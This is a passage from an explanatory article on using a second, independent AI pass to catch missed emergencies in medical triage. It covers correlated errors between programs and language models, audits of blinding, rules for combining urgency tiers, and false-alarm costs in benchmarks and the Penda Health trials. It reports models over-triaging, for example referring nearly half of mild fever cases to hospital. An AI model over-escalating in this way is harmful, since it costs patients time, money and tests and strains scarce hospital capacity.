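Joint misses fall from 13% to under 2%, even though neither pass has become more accurate. A less accurate second pass can even be better than a second run of the same model. If it missed 30% of emergencies at random, regardless of difficulty, the joint miss rate would be 6%, less than half the rate from running the same model twice.

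The mathematics doesn't show how to find a second pass whose misses have a negative covariance with the first's. Such a covariance seems unlikely when both passes read the same transcript, since a vague complaint or a missing symptom makes a case harder for almost anyone.

### What happened when programmers and coding agents worked separately

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how much difficulty varies between inputs. Knight and Leveson supplied some in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

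Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 126 tests, judging by the statistic that Knight and Leveson report (z = 100.51).

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities, so having the same teachers can't fully explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. They caution that they tested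 only one small program, and that their result doesn't make N-version programming useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They tried 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Triage scales also have hard or ambiguous parts, so two models may both read "high-risk situation" too narrowly.

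Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for single programs to 131 for groups of three that voted. By a rough calculation from the same figures, the groups would have averaged well under one failure each if the programs had failed independently. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reached a consistent conclusion about earlier software, that diversity clearly brings some gain but nobody agrees on how much.

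### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although there was no publicly stated link between the models.

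More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy. Such an allowance is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The simplest version is

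k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where "agreement" means that both models are right or both are wrong. In the invented example above, both passes catch 73% of emergencies and both miss 13%, so observed agreement is 86%. Chance agreement is 68%, and k is 0.56. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probabilities that models give to each option. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and the overlap in mistakes rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise.

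Neither paper measured joint misses in triage, and both used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. Kim and colleagues' main figure also describes which wrong answer two models give, not how often both are wrong. In triage, two passes can disagree and still both miss the emergency, for example if one rates a heart attack "routine" and the other "same day". Identical wrong answers are a separate problem because they look like confirmation.

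More recent work separates random error from shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model varied almost independently around that model's average, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. But the average errors of different models correlated at 0.83 across questions, or at about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. This matches Eckhardt and Lee's model of independent noise around a shared difficulty. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it gives as typical for human forecasters.

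In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A rule that acts on a single urgent answer could use some of the correct answers that a majority vote discards, but it would also act on every false alarm.

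There is less evidence from medicine. Srirag and colleagues found that their six models agreed with each other more than with the correct triage level, but part of that agreement probably came from all six favouring levels 2 and 3. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), models estimated how strongly various factors predict an outcome. The errors of a Claude Opus and a Gemini Flash model correlated at 0.91 on diabetes data and 0.98 on breast cancer data, with only ten estimates for each. Some of the overlap seems to have arisen because the models mixed up a factor's overall association with the outcome and its effect when the other factors are held constant.

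The studies by Mancoridis and Hitzig and by Srirag and colleagues give reasons to expect that two passes will share medical errors. But they don't report the fraction of emergencies that both passes under-triage, which a designer needs to know.

### ARAT: agreement as a blind spot

If a tool sends clinicians only the cases where the two passes disagree, nobody reviews the emergencies that both missed. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) call this "correlated agreement blindness" and measure it in a system named ARAT. Its "agents" are conventional classifiers, not language models, and the main task was sorting alarms on a computer network, with a smaller check on hospital readmissions.

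The network data combine real traffic with simulated attacks. A random forest of 500 decision trees rates each record as normal, low, medium or high severity. A second classifier, k-nearest neighbours, rates it using the labels of the five most similar past records. When the classifiers disagree, ARAT takes the more severe rating. When both rate a record normal but their probabilities are spread widely enough, ARAT sends it to a human analyst, which happens for 6.79% of records. Another model estimates the risk that a rating is too low, and this estimate is used to order the analyst's queue.

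On 82,332 test records, the forest was wrong 19.3% of the time and the nearest-neighbour classifier 19.7%. Both were wrong on 13.4% of records, where independence predicts 3.8%. McDonnell and colleagues also report the correlation φ between the two classifiers' errors:

φ = [P(both wrong) − P₁ × P₂] / √[P₁(1 − P₁) × P₂(1 − P₂)]

P₁ and P₂ are the two error rates. A φ of 0 means no association, and 1 means the classifiers are wrong on exactly the same records. ARAT's φ was 0.612, slightly above the 0.56 in the invented triage example.

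After ARAT took the more severe rating in every disagreement, 1,793 records were still rated too low. The classifiers had agreed on 1,625 of them, or 90.6%. This share is high because the rule had already removed 92.8% of the under-predictions that involved a disagreement. Working backwards from these numbers, agreed errors made up only about 41% of under-predictions before the rule was applied. More importantly, the rule could not correct any of those 1,625 records.

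McDonnell and colleagues' main result is that ARAT rates only 1.70% of records too low, assuming the analyst correctly resolves every record that ARAT sends for review. Before review, ARAT rates 2.18% of records too low and 79.4% exactly right. On the same data, a single CatBoost model (another type of classifier built from decision trees) rates 2.13% too low and 79.5% exactly right. CatBoost also finds 96.2% of the high-severity records, compared with 74.4% for ARAT.

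McDonnell and colleagues object that CatBoost has no review queue and no way to detect correlated failures. They didn't test sending CatBoost's least certain records to an analyst, though a developer could do that too. ARAT does improve on averaging its two classifiers' probabilities, which left 4.80% of records rated too low, but it gives little reason to prefer two mediocre classifiers to one good one.

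The paper's most worrying claim is that the blind spot grows as the classifiers improve. McDonnell and colleagues compared a lighter version of the forest with a heavier one:

| | Lighter forest | Heavier forest |
|---|---|---|
| Forest's accuracy | 80.27% | 80.74% |
| Error correlation φ | 0.584 | 0.612 |
| Classifiers disagree | 15.31% | 13.75% |
| ARAT rates too low, before review | 1.83% | 2.18% |

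The forest became slightly more accurate, but the whole system became slightly less safe. This is only one comparison between two versions, and the heavier forest also used 30 features instead of 37. The change in features, rather than the greater accuracy, may have made the two classifiers more similar. ARAT's detection of high-severity records also rose, from 72.5% to 74.4%.

The medical check used records of patients with diabetes from 130 American hospitals. The classifiers predicted whether a patient would return within 30 days, later or not at all. Their errors were much less correlated, with a φ of 0.283, and joint errors were 1.3 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. Strengthening the forest raised φ by 0.004, well within the margin of error. The diabetes data therefore confirm that classifiers can share errors on medical records, but they provide little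 support for the claim that better classifiers share more errors. Goel and colleagues' results are better evidence for that claim because they cover 130 models.

### Ways to make the passes differ

Sampling the same model again is the cheapest option. It helps when the model misses a case half the time, but does almost nothing when the model nearly always misses it. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the emergency in all 25 runs of the forced-letter asthma case, so a 26th run would very probably have missed it too.

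A different prompt can help more. Allowing a free-text answer made that very hard case easy, but the gain was much smaller across the wider set of scenarios, so the effect isn't dependable. A new prompt may also move the errors to other cases, which is fine for a second pass as long as the first pass gets those cases right.

Which developer's model did better on the asthma case depended on the wording of the prompt, and the average benefit of using another developer's model looks modest. In Kim and colleagues' larger dataset, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6, from an already high baseline. For the numerical estimates, models from the same family were not detectably more correlated than unrelated ones.

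Training the two passes on different data might help more, since many models learn from similar text. A developer could, for example, train the second pass on patients' outcomes while the first relies on general medical text. There is little evidence on how well this works. McDonnell and colleagues attribute ARAT's correlated errors to shared training data and features. This is plausible, but they never varied the training data alone.

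They did vary the method. Replacing the nearest-neighbour classifier with a support vector machine, which separates categories by drawing boundaries between them, had opposite effects on the two datasets:

| | Network alarms | Diabetes readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation φ | 0.612 → 0.518 | 0.283 → 0.696 |
| Classifiers disagree | 13.8% → 23.1% | 45.0% → 21.4% |
| Records rated too low | down 0.64 points | up 3.1 points |

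On the network data, the new classifier made different mistakes from the forest, and taking the more severe rating corrected more of them, but exact accuracy fell from 79.4% to 72.9%. On the diabetes data, the same swap caused the classifiers to make mistakes on the same cases much more often. So a designer can't assume that two methods will complement each other just because they work differently.

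A coded rule is a bigger change of method. In the medication-review log, the rules and the language model each caught a danger that the other could miss, but the patients were synthetic.

None of these changes adds information to the case, so none helps when the warning sign is missing from the transcript. Only different inputs can help in that case, such as measurements from the pharmacy kiosk, an earlier medical record or the answer to a question generated by the second pass. The Californian hospitals' protocol for a rapid ECG adds such an input in heart attack care.

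New information is therefore the most promising way to catch emergencies that look harmless in the transcript. But gathering it takes the patient time, and some of it won't be available at home.

### Auditing the second pass on the first pass's misses

Knight and Leveson start from the usual definition of independence: two events are independent if knowing that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. A developer can check this directly for a pair of passes:

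1. Collect emergencies whose correct tier is known from outcomes or from experts who saw neither pass's answer.
2. Run the first pass and set aside the emergencies it under-triages.
3. Run the second pass on all the emergencies.
4. Compare the second pass's miss rate on the cases that the first pass missed with its miss rate on those that the first pass caught.

If the passes fail independently, the two rates will be about equal. They are far apart both in the invented example and in ARAT, where the figures cover errors in either direction:

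| | Invented triage example | ARAT, network data |
|---|---|---|
| Second is wrong overall | 20% | 20% |
| Second is wrong when the first is right | 9% | 8% |
| Second is wrong when the first is wrong | 65% | 69% |

The last row matters most because it shows how often the second pass also misses the emergencies that the first pass missed. Both would have looked much better as safety checks if judged by the overall miss rate of 20%.

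Rerunning the first pass on the cases it missed shows how many of the misses were due to chance. If the second pass catches no more of those cases than the rerun does, its separate prompt or model adds nothing beyond another attempt.

The audit needs many emergencies. If the first pass misses 20% of 200 emergencies, only 40 cases are left for estimating how often the second pass misses them too. If it misses 26 of those, the estimate is 65%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. Breaking the result down by complaint takes even more cases, but it is worth the effort because a good average can hide a type of patient whom both passes nearly always miss.

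Very low joint miss rates are even harder to establish. To show with 95% confidence that the two passes jointly miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, a developer would need to test them on about 3,000 emergencies without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

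Errors in the reference tiers will also make the passes look more alike than they are. If an expert wrongly labels a patient as an emergency and both passes correctly assign "routine", the audit counts a joint miss. Experts should therefore recheck the joint misses, along with a sample of the other cases, because rechecking only the joint misses can only lower their count.

### Planting a wrong differential upstream

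A second audit checks whether the first pass influences the second. The developer deliberately corrupts the first pass's output and watches whether the second pass's tier moves. For the invented patient, the test could work like this:

1. Run the complete system several times on the original case and record the second pass's tiers.
2. Replace the first pass's output with a wrong one, such as "reflux, certain; no cardiac cause; routine appointment", and leave the patient's words and measurements alone.
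3. Let everything after that point run as usual, including any summary, search or label that depends on the first pass.
4. Record the second pass's tiers again and compare them with the earlier ones.
5. Repeat with other patients, and with planted differentials that are falsely alarming.

The error has to go into the differential before the program uses it, so that the test can find leaks the developer has overlooked. If the program uses the differential to look up medical articles for the second pass, the planted reflux diagnosis will bring in articles about reflux. Planting the error directly in the second pass's prompt would test only how easily a wrong opinion sways the model.

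The comparison is noisy because a model can give the same case different tiers in different runs. If the second pass assigns "emergency" in 80% of runs on the original case and in 60% after the planted error, detecting that drop reliably takes about 80 runs of each version. Comparing the exact text that the second pass receives is quicker. In a properly blinded system, the text is identical with and without the planted error, so any difference shows what leaked.

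If the urgency tiers don't change, the planted error may have been too weak. The developer can check this by showing the error to an unblinded copy of the second pass. If that copy's tiers don't change either, the result provides little evidence about blinding. The MedSafe-Dx experiment with a benign working diagnosis suggests that this is a real possibility.

Passing this test shows that no information from the first pass reached the second, but it doesn't show that the two fail independently. Two blinded runs of the same model would pass, because the planted differential never reaches the second run, and could still both miss 13% of emergencies, as in the invented example. Similarly, Knight and Leveson's students worked separately at two universities, under instructions not to discuss the project, and their programs still failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their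 failures were independent.

The two audits call for different repairs. If the planted error changes the urgency tier, the developer has to find and close a leak. If the tier doesn't change but the second pass still misses most of what the first pass missed, stricter blinding won't help, and the developer has to change the second pass's model, its method or the information it receives.

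## Combining the two tiers and the price in false alarms

Suppose the first pass rates the 58-year-old with indigestion "routine" and the blinded second pass rates the same patient "emergency". The program has to give one answer, using a rule it applies to every user. Most users have nothing dangerous, so a rule that catches more emergencies will usually also send more people to hospital unnecessarily.

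### Four ways to turn two tiers into one

Number the tiers from 1 for self-care to 4 for emergency, the reverse of the ESI order, and let t₁ and t₂ be the tiers from the first and second pass. The designer can choose among four rules:

- Higher of two: the final tier is max(t₁, t₂). The invented patient goes to hospital.
- Agreement: the final tier is min(t₁, t₂), so a case counts as an emergency only if both passes say so. The patient gets a routine appointment.
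- Averaging: the final tier is (t₁ + t₂)/2. Tiers of 2 and 4 average to 3, so the patient gets "same day", which neither pass chose.
- Raise only: the first pass's tier stands unless the second pass assigns a more urgent one. The patient goes to hospital.

If the second pass rates every case, the raise-only rule gives the same answers as the higher-of-two rule. The raise-only rule also allows the program to skip the second pass when the first has already answered "emergency". It also allows the second pass to be an alarm that answers only "emergency" or "no change", so it never turns self-care into a routine appointment.

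Averaging tiers is a poor compromise because the result, "same day", is too slow for a heart attack and unnecessary for reflux. Averaging probabilities works better. If the first pass estimates the risk of an emergency at 0.5% and the second at 4%, the average is 2.25%, which is above the 1% threshold from the earlier example. The average exceeds the threshold whenever either estimate is more than twice the threshold, however low the other is. With a low threshold, averaging probabilities therefore behaves much like the higher-of-two rule. With a threshold of 50%, it behaves more like the agreement rule, since estimates of 90% and 5% average only 47.5%.

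### What the rules do to 1,000 patients

The false-alarm rate is the share of non-emergencies that a tool treats as emergencies, or 1 minus the specificity. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sensitivities of the two passes, f₁ and f₂ their false-alarm rates, and φ the correlation between their errors. For the higher-of-two rule,

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) − φ√[s₁(1 − s₁)s₂(1 − s₂)]

false-alarm rate = f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ − φ√[f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)]

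φ is the correlation among emergencies in the upper formula and among non-emergencies in the lower one, so its value can differ between them.

Suppose 1,000 people use the tool and 50 of them have an emergency. If each pass has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, either pass alone catches 40 emergencies and raises 95 false alarms among the other 950 people. If the errors are uncorrelated, both passes miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of emergencies, so the higher-of-two rule catches 48. But each person without an emergency now has two chances of a false alarm, so the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 19%.

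| Rule | Caught, φ = 0 | False alarms, φ = 0 | Caught, φ = 0.5 | False alarms, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass alone | 40 | 95 | 40 | 95 |
| Higher of two | 48 | 181 | 44 | 138 |
| Both must agree | 32 | 10 | 36 | 52 |

Correlation halves the number of extra emergencies that the higher-of-two rule catches, from eight to four. It also halves the number of extra false alarms, from about 86 to about 43. Each extra emergency therefore costs about 10.7 extra false alarms in both cases. The reason is easiest to see when the two passes are equally accurate, because the second pass then adds

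extra emergencies caught = 50 × s(1 − s)(1 − φ)

extra false alarms = 950 × f(1 − f)(1 − φ)

A second pass that is correlated with the first repeats its judgment more often. The correlation removes the same fraction, φ, of the second pass's useful and useless disagreements, so 1 − φ cancels in their ratio. That leaves (950 × 0.09)/(50 × 0.16) = 10.7 useless disagreements for each useful one.

The effects no longer cancel if the two passes' errors are more strongly correlated on emergencies than on non-emergencies. Suppose φ is 0.5 among emergencies and 0 among non-emergencies. The second pass then adds only four catches but all 86 false alarms, which doubles the ratio to about 21 false alarms per additional emergency caught. If the two φ values are swapped, the ratio falls to about 5. A developer therefore needs to measure φ separately in the two groups. McDonnell and colleagues reported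 a single φ for ARAT that combines missed emergencies with false alarms, so it can't be used to calculate this ratio.

Whether the second pass is worthwhile at 10.7 false alarms per emergency caught depends on how much harm a missed emergency does compared with a false alarm. If a missed emergency does as much harm as 100 false alarms, the second pass is clearly worthwhile, but at ten it does slightly more harm than good. The first pass averages far fewer false alarms per emergency caught (95/40, or about 2.4), so reporting only the average for the whole system would hide the second pass's higher rate.

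The number of extra false alarms for each extra emergency caught also depends heavily on how rare emergencies are. If only 5 of the 1,000 people had an emergency, that number would be about 112 for the same two passes. A rule that works well in an emergency department may therefore be a bad choice for a chat tool whose users mostly have colds and rashes.

### Lowering the first pass's threshold instead

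A developer could also catch more emergencies by making the first pass more cautious instead of adding a second pass. We can compare the two options by how many emergencies each one catches when both raise the same number of false alarms.

For a rough answer, suppose the first pass gives every patient an urgency score and calls the case an emergency if the score is high enough. Suppose also that the scores follow bell curves of equal width for emergencies and non-emergencies. A sensitivity of 80% with a specificity of 90% then means that the centres of the curves are 2.12 standard deviations apart. At any other false-alarm rate f, the first pass's sensitivity is

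sensitivity = Φ(2.12 + Φ⁻¹(f))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. At a false-alarm rate of 19%, the more cautious first pass has a sensitivity of about 89%, and the comparison comes out like this:

| Error correlation | False alarms for both options | Caught by the higher-of-two rule | Caught by a more cautious first pass |
|---|---|---|---|
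| 0 in both groups | 181 | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| 0.5 in both groups | 138 | 44.0 | 42.8 |
| 0.5 among emergencies, 0 among the rest | 181 | 44.0 | 44.7 |

Without correlation, the second pass is really worth three emergencies, not eight, because the developer could have had the other five by moving the threshold. With a φ of 0.5 in both groups it is worth about one. If the passes miss the same emergencies but raise different false alarms, the second pass is slightly worse than a threshold change that costs nothing to run. These figures depend on the bell curves, which real scores won't follow exactly, so a developer has to make the comparison on real cases:

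1. Run both passes on cases with known tiers and count the emergencies caught and the false alarms under the higher-of-two rule.
2. Make the first pass more cautious until it raises the same number of false alarms, and count the emergencies it catches.
3. Run the first pass twice on every case, apply the higher-of-two rule to the two runs, and match the false alarms again.
4. Repeat the count on fresh cases, with the settings from steps 2 and 3 fixed.

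Step 3 repeats the earlier rerun check, now at equal false-alarm rates. Step 4 is needed because a threshold tuned on a small set of cases will perform better on those cases than on others.

A language model that only returns a tier has no threshold to adjust. The developer can create one by asking the model for the probability of an emergency, or by running it ten times and choosing how many "emergency" answers are enough to treat the case as one. Telling the model to be more careful also works as a crude adjustment, but its effect is hard to predict.

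If the two systems disagreed on 10% of emergencies, reliably detecting a difference as small as 44.0 versus 42.8 out of 50 would take data on about 1,400 emergencies. This is a strong reason to try the more cautious first pass before building anything else.

### Perfect safety scores and what they hide

A benchmark that counts only missed emergencies can't measure false alarms. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 synthetic patients with fever, based on statistics from 1,200 real visits to health centres in Oyo State, Nigeria. The models chose between "refer now", "refer today" and "treat here". The safety score was the share of the 100 "refer now" patients for whom the model did not answer "treat here".

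All six models scored 100% on safety. The scoring program could read almost none of the answers from two of them, Qwen 3 32B and GPT OSS 20B, whose accuracy was 1.0% and 0.5%. An unreadable answer counted as safe because it wasn't "treat here", so a program that returned nothing would also have scored 100%. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that caution may explain part of the result and that the benchmark did not measure over-referral.

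Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, set out to measure it with the same 200 patients and three models. Their Escalation Bias Index (EBI) subtracts the share of mild cases that a model correctly keeps at the health centre from the old safety score:

EBI = P(referred, now or today | needs "refer now") − P("treat here" | needs "treat here")

An index of 1 means that the model refers every emergency and every mild case too.

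| Model | Emergencies referred now or today | Emergencies referred now | Mild cases treated locally | EBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 52.5% | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 77.5% | 0.225 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 23% | 95.0% | 0.05 |
| Refer everyone now | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1 |

The index makes false alarms visible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 referred nearly half of the mild cases and sent 51 of the 60 "refer today" patients to hospital immediately. But a model with a low index can still be unsafe. Llama 3.1 8B has the best value in the table, although it told 77 of the 100 emergency patients to go later that day, a delay that could be fatal in meningitis. Reporting the two rates separately is more informative than subtracting them, since a model that was right about only half of the emergencies and half of the mild cases would have an index of 0.

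These results also show how much the effect of the higher-of-two rule depends on which models are paired. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the first pass, a second pass could only add false alarms, because Claude had already caught every emergency. With Llama 3.1 8B first and Claude second, the rule would have raised all 77 delayed emergencies to "refer now". It would also have referred about 20 of the 40 mild cases instead of 2, and sent 51 of the "refer today" patients immediately instead of none. This trade-off looks favorable partly because half of the benchmark's patients are emergencies, a much larger share than in most clinics.

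Gabriel and Olawuyi also rank the models by expected penalty, using three sets of penalties for different kinds of error. If the penalty is very high for missed emergencies and low for referrals, referring everyone immediately beats all three models.

Other parts of the analysis are less reliable. In the "balanced" setting, the paper reports a cost of 1.86 per patient for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.91 for Claude. Its error counts and penalties instead give 0.91 to 1.00 for Llama and 0.71 to 0.90 for Claude, which reverses their order. The summary table also labels Claude and Llama 3.3 as having "conservative escalation bias", although neither meets the paper's definition. One person assigned the correct tiers in the original benchmark, and he founded the company whose triage product runs on Claude Sonnet.

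### How often recent models raise false alarms

Other recent tests found far less over-triage. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 patients' questions about breathing problems to three consumer chatbots in July 2026. A third of the questions described emergencies.

| Model | Under-triage, all questions | Under-triage, emergencies | Over-triage, all questions |
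|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22.0% | 7.3% |

The emergencies already belonged in the top tier, so a model could over-triage only the other 100 questions. The models over-triaged about 8%, 10% and 11% of these. The model with the fewest misses also had the fewest false alarms, which suggests that a better model can reduce both, while changing the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. The numbers are a little uncertain because two or three of each model's answers to the emergency questions don't fit any of the study's categories.

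*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in Chinese on 50 invented cases, half of which needed an emergency department. Sensitivity was 93% to 100%, and specificity was 96% to 100%. The models had more trouble with less urgent cases, recognising 51.5% to 87.9% of those in which the patient could safely stay at home. Restricting a second pass to answering "emergency" or "no change" prevents it from adding to these errors, as it could if it rated all the tiers.

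Cai and colleagues ran every case three times, which allows a small test of taking the most urgent answer. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the emergency in 5 of its 75 runs on the 25 emergency cases. The misses fell on three cases, so at most one case can have been missed in all three runs. Acting on the most urgent of the three answers would therefore have caught at least 24 of the 25 emergencies, with no false alarms, because Claude never sent a non-emergency to the emergency department. Random variation between runs caused many of the misses in this test.

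The error rates were probably low partly because each case was a short, complete description within one specialty, with even the misleading details included in the text. Cai and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study by Franc and colleagues, which used 61 general emergency scenarios and found an over-triage rate of 38.7%. Specificity ranged from 52.5% in the Nigerian benchmark to 100% here, so no published figure can replace measuring a tool's performance on its own users.

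A better classifier can also reduce false alarms in a working service. Included Health's *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance* describes an assistant built on GPT-4 that the American healthcare company offered to half of its patients from June to August 2025. The company used 200 earlier chats to develop a separate risk classifier, which sorted messages into standard, high-risk and emergency. After the company introduced the classifier, the assistant passed 65% fewer standard-risk queries straight to human staff.

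The reduction is large, but the company doesn't give the number of queries before and after, so we can't tell how many false alarms remain. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations judged that the classifier had sorted 80% of queries appropriately. The summary doesn't say how many of the other 20% the classifier rated too low. It mentions a 1.7% share of high-risk cases that failed to trigger the safeguard, and says that the assistant still directed those patients to suitable care. The figures are the company's own, and it presents them as a success, but they do show that an urgency check can lower the workload if it is more specific than the check it replaces.

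### What false alarms cost

False alarms directly harm the people who go to hospital unnecessarily. They lose a day, spend it worried, and may have to pay. The 58-year-old would get an ECG and blood tests, which are safe, but a borderline result can lead to a night in hospital or a scan of the heart's arteries, which involves radiation and sometimes an injected dye. Some tests also find harmless abnormalities that need further tests to explain.

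False alarms also affect other patients. An emergency department has a fixed number of beds and nurses at any moment, so each person who moves up the queue makes someone else wait longer. If half the waiting room is at level 2, the nurse can no longer use that level to decide whom to see next. The effect is worse in places with few hospitals. Gabriel and Olawuyi penalize an unnecessary immediate referral three times as heavily as an unnecessary same-day one, because immediate referrals overwhelm the few hospitals that can treat severe cases.

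The least visible harm of false alarms is that people may start to ignore the tool. In the 1,000-patient example, suppose everyone follows the advice when the first pass works alone. The higher-of-two rule raises the number of emergencies caught from 40 to 48, but it also nearly doubles the false alarms. If wasted trips lead patients to ignore the tool, and one in six people with a real emergency stays home as a result, that cancels the gain. With a correlation of 0.5, it takes only one in eleven to cancel it. Nobody has measured this effect for a triage chatbot, but clinicians do ignore alerts, as Penda Health found in Kenya.

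The American College of Surgeons has traditionally asked trauma systems to keep under-triage to about 5% or less, and accepted over-triage of roughly 25% to 35% in return. A designer can't copy these limits directly, because trauma centres often calculate the rates differently. One common method defines over-triage as the share of patients given the full trauma team who turned out not to need it, and under-triage as the share of patients not given the full team who did need it.

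By that method, the first pass in the 1,000-patient example has an over-triage rate of 95/135, or 70%, and the higher-of-two rule without correlation has a rate of 79%. The first pass's under-triage rate is only 10/865, or 1.2%, although it misses one emergency in five. It far exceeds the over-triage limit but is well within the under-triage limit, mainly because emergencies are much rarer among people with everyday symptoms than serious injuries are among trauma patients. The general idea of setting a limit on each error before choosing the rule still applies.

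### A second look at the clinician's notes in Kenya

The largest tests of a separate model pass in real care come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, doesn't assign a triage tier. It reads the patient's electronic record while a clinician is writing it and grades the care so far as green, yellow or red. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

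1. The clinician finishes a field, such as the main complaint, the notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to the next one.
2. The program sends the record so far to GPT-4o, along with local guidelines and examples of each colour.
3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
4. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

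The clinician always makes the final decision. In WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinician recalls a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom she took to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to look again at the child's fast heart rate, which was already in the record. She listened to the heart, heard a whooshing sound and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

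AI Consult reads the clinician's own notes and, in the later steps, the diagnosis, so it is not a blinded second pass. Its results are evidence about second checks in general, but not about what blinding adds.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025, after Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were among the researchers.

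The alert burden was heavy. Penda ran the tool in "shadow mode" for some clinicians, recording the alerts without showing them. In 45% to 50% of these clinicians' visits, the tool's first grade for at least one part of the visit was red. A developer could run a second urgency pass the same way and count its false alarms before any patient receives its advice.

Penda had already adjusted the thresholds to keep the number of red alerts down. In early tests, the tool gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history so often that Penda made the standard more lenient, even though the missing questions were reasonable. In another early version, acknowledging a red alert started a new check, which could produce another red alert before the clinician had finished typing.

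At first, clinicians often didn't act on the warnings. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red grade, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then assigned mentors, tracked each clinician's unresolved alerts and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The share that started red also fell with the tool, from 45% to 35%, so clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some of the problems before the tool flagged them.

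The doctors found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of the visits that ended with a red grade for diagnosis, 35.3% of those that ended yellow and 20.5% of those that ended green. The colours were therefore informative, but more than half of the final red grades had no matching error. For the choice of tests, the colours did not distinguish visits with errors from those without. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29), so some of the apparent false alarms may have been justified.

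Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that two patients who died during the study might have survived if clinicians had followed the tool's alerts. In one of these cases, a clinician had ignored several red alerts.

A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether patients did better with the tool. It randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days, for example because symptoms didn't resolve, in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but plausible values ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher.

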